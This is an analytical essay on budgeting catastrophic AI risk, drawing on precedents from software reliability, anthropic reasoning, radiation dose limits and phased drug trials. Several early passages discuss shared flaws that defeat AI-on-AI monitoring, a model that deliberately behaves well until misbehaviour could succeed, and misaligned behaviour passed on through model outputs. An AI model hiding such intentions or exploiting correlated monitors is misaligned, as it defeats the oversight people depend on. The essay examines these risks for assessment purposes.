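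An assessor therefore can't safely assume that a successor model's flaws are all new or all inherited. Charging both models in full against the risk budget is safe however many flaws they share. A developer who wants a lower charge for the second model should have to show that the first model's record applies to it.

Shared flaws also weaken backups. Suppose a developer uses one model to monitor another. Each has a 1% chance of having a flaw that would defeat the monitoring if both had it. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both models have it is one in 10,000. If the flaw comes from a base model they share, the chance is one in 100. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, call the assumption of independent failure unrealistic even for systems designed to differ.

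### When a quiet record misleads

The first Ariane 5 launch, in 1996, had both a flaw inherited from a successful predecessor and a backup that shared it. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the navigation software was practically the same as on Ariane 4. One routine served no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. It converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a number format with a fixed upper limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so about 37 seconds into the flight the value exceeded the limit and the active navigation unit shut down. The backup unit, which ran identical software, had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier.

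Ariane 4's successful flights did not reveal this flaw because the value stayed within the limit on that rocket's trajectory. The engineers could have found the error on the ground by feeding the unit simulated data from Ariane 5's trajectory, but nobody ran that test. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board saw "a definite risk" in treating the equipment's use on Ariane 4 as proof that it would work on Ariane 5.

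When conditions change less drastically, an old record still has some value. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has driven safely through the winter and will now drive in summer. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, yet 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide only as much evidence as about 120 summer ones. More winter driving soon stops helping, because the remaining doubt is about whether summer is more dangerous.

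The problem remains even when the assessor is certain that the new system is better. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) found that an assessor who starts from the old system's risk estimates and updates them on the new system's quiet record will be too optimistic. For example, suppose in the hidden-flaw model that an update leaves the chance of a flaw at 1% but makes a flawed model ten times less likely to do harm on any given day. The updated model is safer, but an assessor who still uses the old daily figure will conclude after 1,000 quiet days that the remaining risk is about four in a billion per day. The correct figure is nearly four in a million, because a flaw that seldom causes harm could easily have stayed hidden that long.

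Some flaws may not show until the stakes rise. A model that would misuse control of a power grid can't do so while it answers customers' questions. If its daily risk in that job is zero with or without the flaw, then 1,000 days without an incident leave the chance of the flaw unchanged at 1%. The same is true of a model that deliberately behaves well until misbehaviour could succeed. Giving either model control of the grid should count as a new exposure, with the same charge as for a model with no record.

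### Whether survival counts as evidence

Extinction would leave nobody to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who rely on past frequencies will therefore systematically underestimate the risk of such catastrophes. If the hidden flaw would cause extinction, anyone who looks back on day 100 is bound to find 100 quiet days, whether or not the model is flawed. On this view, the quiet days are no evidence against the flaw, so its probability should stay at 1%.

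Their main example is about supervolcanoes. Suppose that each generation has a 50% chance of an eruption, and that an eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone. A generation then has a 5% chance of an eruption that people survive and a 50% chance of no eruption. Survivors would expect to find eruptions in about one generation in 11 (0.05 ÷ 0.55), although the true rate is 5.5 times as high.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. Survivors know how many eruptions are in their record, but they also know that they survived. Their survival points to a low rate, because a species that faced a 50% chance of eruption in every generation would probably have died out. Thomas shows that this cancels the survivorship bias in the record, so survivors should expect the true rate to be close to the one they observe. A history of 11 generations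 with one survived eruption is about 72 times more likely if the true rate is one in 11 than if it is one in two.

To test whether it matters that survivors could not have observed their own extinction, Thomas imagines a Martian who watches the Earth from safety. She could have seen humanity die out, so when it survives, she can lower her estimate of the danger. A person on Earth can know everything she knows about the Earth's history, and differs only in knowing that he lives on Earth rather than Mars. Thomas sees no reason why that should change the person's estimate of the eruption rate. By the same argument, people on Earth can lower their estimate of the chance of the hidden flaw from 1% to 0.37% after 100 quiet days, as they would for any other catastrophe.

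Thomas's argument depends on a principle about how to treat known chances when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist, and he acknowledges that philosophers disagree about it. But the case for learning from survival seems stronger for an AI release than for ancient eruptions, because the people who will look back on day 100 are already alive on day one. They can say in advance that their chance of surviving until then is 37% if the model is flawed and 100% if it is sound, so their survival is some evidence that the model is sound.

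The dispute has little effect on most budgets. A catastrophe that kills a million people leaves billions of witnesses, so the selection argument doesn't apply to it. Even for extinction, a regulator who counts the full 1% against the budget when a model is released doesn't need to settle the dispute for that model. The dispute matters when a developer cites the lack of a catastrophe so far as a reason to count less risk for a successor. A cautious regulator could then refuse the reduction where the danger is extinction.

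Ordinary survivorship bias is a more practical concern. Thomas gives the example of a man who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. He learns little about the diet from them, because he chose them for having lived so long. If a developer had withdrawn some models after near misses, a regulator would make the same mistake by judging it only on the models still in service.

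### Releases that nobody can undo

In the examples so far, a developer could stop the risk by withdrawing the model. Switching off the hidden-flaw model after 30 days uses 0.26% of the budget and avoids the other 0.74%. Publishing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, removes that option, because anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. The later risk is then committed risk, so a regulator should count the full 1% against the budget on the day of publication. Radiation regulators do something similar with the "committed dose" from radioactive material that stays in the body. If a regulator counted each day's risk only as the day passed, a developer could publish on the last day of a ten-year budget period and leave almost all the risk to the next budget.

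The size of the charge depends on how long the weights stay dangerous. Suppose they carry an independent risk of 0.1% in the first year. If that rate continues for 20 years, the total is about 2%. If it halves every year, perhaps because defences improve, the total is about 0.2%. The risk could also rise, since users can train away a model's safeguards or connect it to tools that did not exist when the developer tested it. A developer who asks for a low charge should therefore have to explain why the danger will fall.

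A few years without a catastrophic attack would be only weak evidence that the published weights are safe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the weights are good enough to help someone build a biological weapon, and that, if they are, the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% a year. After five years without one, the chance that the weights are good enough is still 9.6%. If the developer found by then that the risk was higher than it had thought, it could respond only by helping to build defences.

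Theft can cause the same irreversible release. If there is a 2% chance each year that someone steals a model's weights, and a 1% chance that stolen weights lead to a catastrophe, keeping the weights adds a 0.02% risk of catastrophe a year, which counts against the budget. This applies even to a model that the developer uses only internally, and it continues until the developer deletes every copy. If a theft occurs, the risk rises to 1%, and the regulator has to immediately count whatever part of that 1% it hasn't already counted.

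Withdrawing a model may leave some risk behind, even if the model never left the developer's own servers, because other developers may already have trained their models on its outputs. Experiments by Cloud and colleagues suggest that such outputs can pass on misaligned behaviour, at least between closely related models. The charge at release should include any risk that would remain after withdrawal.

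## Rules for spreading exposure over years: radiation dose limits

Since the 1950s, radiation regulators have divided a long-run allowance of risk among individual years. A radiation worker receives many small exposures over a career, and each may add slightly to the chance of a fatal cancer. Regulators have tried a lifetime total, annual limits and five-year averages, and in July 2026 the United States proposed another change.

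### Dose as a unit of risk

Regulators measure exposure in sieverts or, in the United States, in rem. One sievert is 100 rem, so 5 rem is 50 millisieverts (mSv). Both units account for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches, so regulators can add up doses from X-rays, neutrons and inhaled dust.

High doses of radiation damage tissue directly, causing effects such as skin burns. These effects occur only above a threshold dose, so a limit below that threshold prevents them. Under the linear no-threshold model, cancer has no such threshold. The probability of a fatal cancer rises in proportion to the dose, while its severity does not depend on the dose. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, the rule proposed in July 2026, uses a coefficient of 5 in 10,000 per rem, or 5% per sievert. At that rate, a dose of 20 mSv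 carries a 0.1% risk of fatal cancer, and a dose of 1 mSv carries a risk of one in 20,000.

Because of this proportionality, a regulator can budget dose as if it were risk. Ten years at 10 mSv a year carry the same risk as one year at 100 mSv. If doses up to 10 mSv a year were harmless, the first plan would carry no risk and the second might carry a good deal, so the regulator could not compare them by total dose alone.

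The model is partly a cautious assumption, because most of the evidence comes from people who received high doses, such as survivors of the atomic bombs. If 10,000 people each receive 10 mSv, the model predicts five extra deaths from cancer. These would be hard to detect, because about 2,000 of the group would die of cancer anyway, and chance could easily move that number by 40. The Federal Radiation Council's *Background material for the development of radiation protection standards* (1960) concluded that there was too little evidence to say whether a threshold existed, and advised the US government to allow for harm down to the lowest doses. More recently, two large studies of radiation workers have so far supported a linear relation between dose and risk for some cancers even at low doses, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026).

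### A lifetime total that grew each year

The Federal Radiation Council endorsed a limit on the dose a worker could accumulate by age N:

5(N − 18) rem

Under the first limit, a 30-year-old could have accumulated up to 60 rem. If she had received only 20, she could still receive the other 40 at any later time. A second limit, of 3 rem in any 13 consecutive weeks, kept her from receiving more than 12 rem a year.

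The formula favored people who started late. Someone who first worked with radiation at 40 began with a reserve of 110 rem. He could receive 12 rem every year for more than 15 years before reaching the lifetime limit. At today's risk coefficient, each of those years would add 0.6 percentage points to his risk of a fatal cancer.

Few workers came near these totals. According to the Atomic Energy Commission, about one radiation worker in 100 received more than 3 rem in 1958, and about three in 1,000 received more than 5 rem. The Federal Radiation Council expected accumulated doses over a 50-year career to stay well below the 250 rem the formula permitted, provided that the same people did not receive the high doses every year.

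Regulators moved to annual limits in stages. A 1975 table from an American advisory body, reprinted in OSHA's *Maximum Permissible Dose Equivalent for Occupational Exposure*, kept the lifetime formula but added two annual limits. One was 5 rem for planning work, and the other was a looser limit of 10 to 15 rem for assessing a year's dose afterwards. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose advice most national regulators follow, left the formula out of its 1977 recommendations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted most of those recommendations in 1991, with a limit of 5 rem a year.

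One reason to prefer annual limits is that a lifetime limit requires each new employer to find out what dose a worker received in every earlier job. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now describes annual limits as "essentially fractionated lifetime totals" and says that total lifetime exposure is not practical to measure.

An annual limit also removes the allowance that a late starter would have built up under the formula. Someone who starts at 40 and works until 65 can receive at most 125 rem, whereas the formula would have allowed 235. For someone who starts at 18 and works until 65, both rules allow 235 rem. Dropping the formula therefore lowered the maximum for some people without changing the average annual allowance and, judging by the 1958 figures, probably made little difference to most employers.

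### Averages over five years and over a career

The annual dose limit for workers fell about ninefold between 1934 and 1958, when it reached the equivalent of 50 mSv, according to the ICRP's *1990 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1991). Those recommendations lowered it again. The current limit, given in ICRPaedia's *Dose limits*, is 20 mSv a year averaged over defined five-year periods, with no more than 50 mSv in any one year.

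At 5% per sievert, a worker who receives the ICRP's limit of 100 mSv in five years adds 0.5 percentage points to their risk of fatal cancer. The American limit allows 250 mSv over the same period, which adds 1.25 points. Over a career from age 18 to 65, the added risk could reach about 4.7 points under the ICRP limit and 12 points under the American one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to follow the ICRP in 1991, citing its regulatory experience, and in 2012 the commissioners rejected a staff proposal to prepare the case for a lower limit. Both bodies use the linear model, so they disagree mainly about how much risk a worker should bear and what it would cost to reduce it.

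Under the ICRP's five-year average, a worker can offset a high dose with low doses in either earlier or later years. For example, a worker may receive 50 mSv in each of the first two years if the next three add nothing. But if the periods are fixed, a worker could receive 50 mSv in each of the last two years of one period and the first two of the next, for a total of 200 mSv in four years, while each period still averaged 20 mSv a year. A regulator can prevent this with a rolling limit, which counts each year together with the four before it.

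NASA's 2022 health standard limits an astronaut's radiation dose over a whole career to 600 mSv, which at 5% per sievert is a 3% risk. The earlier standard fixed the risk at about that level and let the permitted dose vary with age and sex, partly because an older astronaut has fewer years left in which a cancer could develop. The single dose limit is simpler and gives everyone the same access to missions, but the risk at the limit now varies with age and sex. A career limit also does little to control how quickly the dose accumulates, since one long mission could use most of it.

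### Shares for each source, and doses still to come

The dose limit for members of the public is 1 mSv a year above natural background. Seventy years at that limit would add about 0.35 percentage points to a person's risk of dying of cancer, which is already about 20% for Americans. According to ICRPaedia, dose limits apply to the sum of a person's exposures from regulated sources, so no single plant can safely expose people to the full 1 mSv.

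Regulators deal with this by setting a lower figure, called a constraint, for each installation. In the United States, a site's releases of radioactive material to the air should not give anyone more than 0.1 mSv a year. Ten sites would have to expose the same person at that level before the total reached the public limit. In 1960, the Federal Radiation Council saw no need to divide the population's dose among sources, because the total was so far below the guide. Such a division becomes more important as sources multiply, so it is also relevant to dividing a risk budget among AI developers.

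The July 2026 proposal would raise the constraint on releases from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year, so four sites rather than ten could use up the public limit of 1 mSv. For someone exposed at the constraint for 70 years, the added risk of a fatal cancer would rise from about 0.04% to 0.09%. A plant that could not meet the new constraint at reasonable cost could propose a higher one for itself, below 1 mSv. Two neighbouring plants with constraints of 0.6 mSv could then together expose a person to more than the public limit while each met its own constraint. The case for relaxing the constraint is that few sites need even the old one. An Environmental Protection Agency study of 412 facilities found that most gave nobody more than 0.01 mSv a year, and none exceeded 0.1 mSv.

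Some doses continue long after the exposure that caused them. A worker who inhales plutonium dust may carry it for decades. Regulators calculate the dose it will deliver over the following 50 years, called the committed dose, and count all of it in the year of intake. If the dust will deliver 0.5 mSv a year for 40 years, the worker's record shows 20 mSv in the first year and nothing from that dust afterwards. Without this rule, an employer could stay within each annual limit while workers built up future doses that nobody could prevent.

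### The duty to go below the limit

Under the linear model, a worker at 49 mSv faces almost the same risk as one at 51, but a limit alone gives an employer a reason to protect only the second. Radiation protection therefore adds a duty to keep every dose "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), taking economic and social factors into account. This resembles the British duty to keep reducing risks, described earlier.

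According to the ICRP, until the 1950s people tended to treat compliance with the limit as good enough. They knew of the advice to keep doses as low as possible but seldom applied it consciously. The later emphasis on keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA) substantially reduced individual doses. The limits came to matter in far fewer situations, and most of the protection now comes from the duty to reduce doses.

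It is hard to decide when to stop reducing doses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance values each person-rem avoided (one rem to one person) at $5,200. At a risk of 5 deaths per 10,000 person-rem, this comes to about $10.4 million per death prevented. A $100,000 shield that spares a maintenance crew 30 person-rem costs about $3,300 per person-rem, so it is worth installing. If it spared them only 10, it would cost $10,000 per person-rem and would not be worth installing.

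### The American proposal of July 2026

In May 2025, President Trump issued an executive order telling the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear model. The agency later proposed removing ALARA from its regulations altogether. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that it kept the linear model because it found no alternative with enough scientific support. The NRC also considered treating doses below a fixed level as safe, but rejected the idea partly because a 2020 analysis suggested that any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 1 rem, well below the annual limit of 5 rem.

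In place of ALARA, employers would follow a "graded approach", taking more precautions as doses approach the limit. As they do now, workers who expect more than 0.1 rem a year would need training, and those who expect more than 0.5 rem would need individual monitoring. Above these levels, employers could use the $5,200 price to decide whether a further precaution was worthwhile. The NRC's planned guidance would let a plant skip this analysis for the public when the projected public dose was below 0.25 mSv a year.

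The annual limit would stay at 5 rem, but an employer could authorise up to 10 rem in a year for a worker with enough unused dose. The employer would start with 25 rem and subtract what the worker had received in the current year and the four before it:

- After four years at 2 rem each, 17 rem remain, so the worker may receive the maximum of 10.
- After four years at 4 rem each, 9 rem remain, and the worker may receive all 9.
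- After four years at 5 rem each, only 5 rem remain, so there can be no extension.

This rule lets workers use dose left over from earlier years but not draw on future years. A worker cannot receive 10 rem now by promising to receive none next year. Unused dose expires, unlike the reserve under the 1950s formula, but the calculation again seems to favour newcomers, who would start with a full 25 rem. Minors and women who have declared a pregnancy could not take part.

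| Rule | Most in one year | Most in five years | Added risk over the five years | What happens to unused dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5(N − 18) formula | 120 mSv | 600 mSv | 3% | Never expires |
| US annual limit | 50 mSv | 250 mSv | 1.25% | Lost at the end of the year |
| ICRP average | 50 mSv | 100 mSv in each defined period | 0.5% | Lost at the end of the period |
| NRC extension (proposed) | 100 mSv | 250 mSv when authorised | 1.25% | Usable for four more years |

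The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the five-year test as a condition for authorising an extension. If ordinary years had to meet only the 5 rem limit, a worker with four years at zero could receive 10 rem in each of the next two years and 5 rem in each of the three after that, for a total of 35 rem over those last five years. The regulator would have to apply the test every year, whether or not anyone had asked for an extension, to hold every five-year total to 25 rem.

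The NRC argues that a worker who stayed below the limit in earlier years ran less risk than the agency had judged acceptable, so the difference "could be safely used" later. Current rules allow "planned special exposures" above the annual limit, but these require a full record of the worker's lifetime dose, and no employer has used one since they became available in 1991. Employers instead bring in extra workers or add shielding, which the NRC thinks can cost more than the risk justifies.

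Under the linear model, the NRC is right about the extra workers. Giving one person 8 rem adds 0.4% to that person's risk, while splitting the dose between two people adds 0.2% to each, so the expected number of deaths is the same. If the employer would otherwise have used shielding, the extension raises the total dose, because it replaces a precaution that would have lowered it. Saved dose can also raise total exposure without raising any limit. Most workers never come close to 5 rem, so most of their allowance now expires unused, and an extension would turn some of it into exposure.

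Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University and a member of the ICRP, told Nuclear News that she did not see how the NRC could extend the annual limit without considering lifetime exposure. Her point has some force, since the existing special exposures have a lifetime cap of 25 rem and the new extensions would have none. But the ordinary limit of 5 rem a year has no lifetime cap either, and under the linear model each additional rem adds the same risk, whatever dose a worker has already received. The case for a lifetime limit therefore depends on how much total risk one person should bear. Martinez also worries that employers might reward workers for accepting higher doses, which would make their consent less free.

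The dispute over ALARA is about what the limit is for. The NRC says inspectors and employers have come to treat ALARA as a demand to reduce doses whenever they can, with no reasonable stopping point. It also finds that companies differ widely in what they will spend to avoid a dose, and generally spend well above its guide price. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*).

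The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) replies that the agency has kept the science but dropped the principle that follows from it. The NRC's claim that reducing public doses below the limit is not in itself necessary for health, and serves only to leave a margin, is hard to defend against this criticism. On the linear model, halving a dose of 0.9 mSv halves the risk, just as halving a dose above the limit does. The complaint that ALARA has no stopping point is also reasonable, but the guide price already provides one. The NRC could have made that price the test under ALARA. It considered merely clarifying the principle, but decided that this would not fix the problem permanently.

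The expected savings are small, at about $9.5 million a year for the whole industry and less than $1 million for federal and state regulators. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University who thinks that people have consistently misinterpreted ALARA, told Nuclear News that the savings could disappear if workers asked for more pay to accept higher doses.

The proposal would also reduce what the NRC learns about mistakes. Employers would have to report an unplanned dose above the annual limit only if the worker's five-year total passed 25 rem (Kriha, Hill and Craddock, 2026, *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework*). Under that rule, they would not have to report an accident that gave 15 rem to a worker with no earlier exposure.

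The rule was still a proposal when *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) covered it on 27 August 2026, four days before public comments closed. McDermott reported that the agency expected to finish the rule within months, and the law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects lawsuits. Anyone who relies on the American rules should check whether a final version has appeared since.

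### Using these rules for AI

A badge can record a radiation worker's dose, but no instrument can measure the probability that an AI model will cause a catastrophe, so an AI regulator has to divide up estimates. The public dose from a nuclear plant is a closer comparison, because it is often too small to measure directly. Regulators calculate it for an imaginary neighbour who eats local food and spends as much time near the plant as anyone plausibly could. An AI assessor can make similarly cautious assumptions about how people will use a model, but has no physical release to measure as a starting point.

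The Federal Radiation Council suggested that agencies keep their original measurements, so that they could recalculate old doses if scientists changed their view of how harmful each type of radiation was. An AI developer could likewise record how many copies of a model ran, for how long and with what access. If assessors later decide that each day of use was ten times riskier than they had thought, they can correct the total. The ICRP has advised against correcting old doses when its weighting factors change, but estimates of AI risk may change by far more than those factors do.

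Radiation also harms people individually. If 1,000 workers each receive 20 mSv, the model predicts one extra death on average, with no added harm to the other 999. Hiring another 1,000 workers at the same dose doubles the expected deaths, although every worker is still within the limit. Separate limits for AI companies would likewise let the total risk grow as more companies are added. Employers can reduce each worker's dose by dividing the work among more people, but dividing AI work between two companies does not make a disaster that threatens everyone less likely. The constraints on nuclear sites are a better precedent, provided the regulator makes them add up to a fixed total.

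Risk is less proportional to exposure for AI than for radiation. A worker's tenth year at 10 mSv adds about as much risk as the first, but in the earlier example of a model with a possible hidden flaw, nearly all the risk fell in the first year of use. A developer who used an old, well-tested model for one year less and a new one for one year more would greatly increase the risk without changing the total time in use. Any carry-over rule for AI should therefore measure exposure by the probability of catastrophe rather than by days of use or number of releases.

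When a risk budget is measured in probability, the reasoning behind ALARA applies to AI with fewer doubts than it does to radiation. The budget already counts the chance of harm, so nobody has to assume that harm rises linearly with dose. Lowering the probability of a given catastrophe from 0.4% to 0.3% prevents as much expected harm as lowering it from 1.4% to 1.3%, so a developer has the same reason to make the reduction whether the risk is above or below a 1% ceiling. The NRC's experience suggests that a regulator who requires developers to keep reducing risk below the ceiling should also say how much they must spend on it. The $5,200 figure would be a poor starting point, because it comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks of their own deaths, and a catastrophe could also destroy the society that would bear the loss.

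## Rules for staging exposure and error: drug trials and drug impurities

Radiation regulators start from a dose whose effects they know fairly well, but drug regulators often have to decide how many people may take a substance before anyone knows how it affects people. They therefore let exposure grow in stages. They limit the harm a trial may do to its participants, the chance that the trial reaches a false conclusion, and the cancer risk from impurities in the medicine. A false conclusion doesn't injure anyone by itself, so a regulator can't add its probability to the probabilities of injury.

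### A few people first

Drug developers have traditionally tested medicines in phases, as Emens, Butterfield and colleagues explain in *Cancer immunotherapy trials* (2016). Phase 1 gives the drug to a small group, often a few dozen healthy volunteers, to find out which doses people tolerate. Phase 2 enrols more people, usually patients, to learn about side effects and look for signs of benefit. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or the standard treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, and phase 4 monitors the drug after it goes on sale.

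The phases can merge when the early benefits are large. The phase 1 trial of the cancer drug pembrolizumab began in 2011 and grew to more than 1,200 patients. American regulators approved the drug for advanced melanoma in 2014. Those patients had far more to gain from learning quickly whether the drug worked than healthy volunteers do.

A phase 1 trial also raises the dose in stages. One group of volunteers, called a cohort, receives a low dose, and the next cohort receives a higher one only if the results allow it. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) expects a single person in each cohort to receive the drug first, sometimes alongside one person on placebo. The investigators then wait and review the results before treating the others. Before raising the dose, they review the whole cohort and look again at earlier ones, because a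 reaction may appear on day seven, after they decided to continue based on 48 hours of data.

The sponsor has to write the stopping rules in advance. Dosing of healthy volunteers stops if one person has a serious reaction (one with an outcome such as a threat to life or a stay in hospital) that the drug may have caused, or if two people in the same cohort have reactions that are severe in intensity but not serious. The investigators may not repeat a dose that triggered a rule against going higher. A protocol can allow a review to run longer than planned, but the sponsor has to submit a formal amendment to shorten it.

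### Six men in one hour

The European rules grew out of a trial that went wrong in London on 13 March 2006. Eight healthy men took part in the first human test of TGN1412, an antibody that activates the immune system's T cells. Six received the drug and two a placebo, with infusions ten minutes apart. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that five of the six men given the drug had severe headaches that began 50 to 90 minutes after their infusions, and all six had back pain within 95 minutes. Within 16 hours all six were critically ill, with failing lungs and kidneys. They all survived, but two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

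The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) gives 8:00 as the start of the first infusion and 9:00 as the time the sixth man received the drug. Attarwala (2010) writes in *TGN1412* that the first man was already reacting when the last received his dose. The recorded times barely allow this, since the earliest headache came 50 minutes after an infusion. Waiting two hours after dosing the first man would probably have spared the other five. The blood tests could not have given a warning, because under the protocol, samples taken eight hours after the infusion were to be sent to a laboratory elsewhere.

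The dose made the volunteers ill even though it had seemed very cautious, at one five-hundredth of what monkeys had tolerated. Emens and colleagues explain that monkeys' T cells lose the receptor TGN1412 binds to as they mature into a certain type of memory cell, while human T cells keep it. In people, those cells released the inflammatory signals that caused the illness. A starting dose based on the smallest amount expected to have any effect in humans would have been about 200 times lower. *First in human dose calculation of a single-chain bispecific antibody targeting glioma* reports that the London dose occupied about 90% of the target receptors, whereas a safe first dose of such an antibody typically occupies far less than 10%.

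The dose was therefore a shared cause, dangerous to all six men or to none. The Royal Statistical Society's report shows why this matters with two imaginary researchers, Smith and Jones. Jones is certain that a drug harms 0.9% of the people who take it. Smith sees a 99% chance that it harms 0.1% of them and a 1% chance that it harms 80%. Both put the risk to the first volunteer at about 0.9%. If that volunteer reacts badly, Jones still puts the risk to the second at 0.9%, but Smith now puts it at 71%.

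Suppose each researcher wants to treat six people, either all at once or one at a time, stopping after the first injury.

| | Jones (independent reactions) | Smith (possible shared cause) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected injuries, all at once | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Expected injuries, one at a time | 0.053 | 0.016 |
| Chance of at least one injury, either way | 5.3% | 1.6% |

Treating people one at a time prevents about 70% of the expected injuries in Smith's case but only 2% in Jones's. In both cases, the chance that somebody gets hurt stays the same. Drug regulators can accept that because one injury is much better than six. With a catastrophe risk budget, the first event is what matters, so staging an AI release uses less of the budget only if it makes that first event less likely.

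The Royal Statistical Society also points out that a limit on each person's risk is easy to evade. If a drug carries a risk of one in 5,000 and the limit is one in 10,000, the sponsor can recruit two volunteers and give one of them, chosen at random, a placebo. Each now faces a risk of one in 10,000, but the expected number of injuries has not changed. The Society therefore recommends that regulators judge a trial by the total number of serious reactions they expect from it, and that the individual risk be left for volunteers to consider when deciding whether to take part.

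### How long to wait

According to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*, an expert group set up by the British government recommended that researchers in such trials give the first dose to one person and then wait long enough for any reaction to develop. The statisticians call this wait a "proper interval", and its length depends on the drug. Two hours might have been enough to reveal the danger of TGN1412, but a month was too short for fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug.

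Attarwala recounts that 43 patients took fialuridine for two or four weeks in a pilot study with no initial sign of liver damage. In the thirteenth week of a longer trial, one patient's liver suddenly began to fail. The investigators stopped the drug for everyone, but it had already built up in the patients' DNA. Seven suffered severe liver damage; five of them died, and two survived only with transplants. The stopping rule worked as intended but too late to prevent most of the harm, because that risk was already committed by week 13.

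Waiting between volunteers also lengthens a trial. If 12 volunteers, six of them on placebo, enter one after another, the trial needs 11 intervals for each dose. Treating them in pairs, one on the drug and one on placebo, cuts this to five and still never exposes two people to the drug at once. The Royal Statistical Society notes that tiny doses raised in tiny steps could bring the risk close to zero, but would add several years to a drug's development, and it doubts that the public would want this. Caution also can't prevent every surprise. In 2016 a volunteer died in a French trial, even though researchers had already studied other drugs of the same type in people. *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018* records that the European Medicines Agency revised its guideline after this death.

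A cautious restart can recover some of what a failed trial loses. Researchers later gave healthy volunteers very low doses of TAB08. *Self-Recognition Sensitizes Mouse and Human Regulatory T Cells to Low-Dose CD28 Superagonist* describes TAB08 as TGN1412 under a new name, while *In or out of control* describes it as a re-engineered version. The volunteers' results were good enough to justify trials in patients with rheumatoid arthritis.

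### What an uneventful trial rules out

A trial in which nobody comes to harm doesn't show that the risk is zero. If each of n people independently faces a risk p, the chance that all of them escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest risk that remains compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons for groups of more than 30 patients.

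| People treated without harm | Upper limit on the risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

If a single volunteer stays well, that rules out only dangers that would strike almost everyone. TGN1412 was such a danger, so treating one man first would have worked well. At the other end of the table, if 3,000 people are treated without harm, the risk could still be as high as one in 1,000. If a million people then took the drug, it could harm 1,000 of them. Ruling out a risk above one in 10,000 would take 30,000 people, more than most trials can recruit, so some side effects come to light only in phase 4.

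The rule also assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones. Before 2006, the record for healthy volunteers looked reassuring. The Royal Statistical Society cites a survey in which drug companies' own units had recorded 18,671 participations without a death or a life-threatening reaction. By the rule of three, the risk of such a reaction was below about one in 6,200. That bound applied to the average drug in the survey and was little help in judging the risk of TGN1412, an antibody that acted on the immune system in a new way and nearly killed all six of the men who received it.

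Assessors should also avoid treating the upper limit as their best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that this caution can lead to worse decisions later. Suppose a doctor has to choose between an old drug with 3,000 uneventful treatments and a new one with 300. If she compares the upper limits, the new drug looks ten times as dangerous, and she will reject it even if chemists have good reason to think it safer. The paper recommends expressing everything known about the risk before the trial as a probability distribution, then updating it with the trial results.

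There is no neutral way to avoid that judgement. An assessor who starts by treating every level of risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely will estimate the risk after 3,000 uneventful cases at one in 3,002. The Jeffreys prior, another common starting point, gives one in 6,002. The gap is modest here, but both figures come mostly from the number of people in the trial, not from knowledge of the drug.

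### A budget for false conclusions

By convention, a phase 3 trial succeeds if a drug with no effect would less than 5% of the time produce a result as strong as the one observed. That 5% is a budget for false positives. A committee that monitors the trial may want to look at the data before the end, so that it can stop the trial if the drug clearly works. Each look gives an ineffective drug another chance to succeed by luck. With five equally spaced looks and a 5% threshold at each, an ineffective drug would succeed about 14% of the time.

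Adding the five chances gives 25%, and treating them as independent gives 23%. The true figure is lower because each look includes all the earlier data, so the looks are correlated, much like a model's daily risks when they share a hidden flaw.

Statisticians have designed stricter thresholds that keep the total chance of a false positive at 5%. Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977 that the committee use the same threshold at every look, which for five looks is 0.0158. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979 that the threshold start extremely low and rise. At the first of five looks, their method stops the trial only for a result that an ineffective drug would produce once in 200,000 trials. The threshold rises to 0.0417 by the last look, close to the ordinary 0.05.

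The choice of thresholds affects which trials succeed. A trial that reaches its fifth look with a p-value of 0.03 succeeds under O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds but fails under Pocock's. A trial with a p-value of 0.01 at the first look stops early as a success under Pocock's thresholds but continues under O'Brien and Fleming's.

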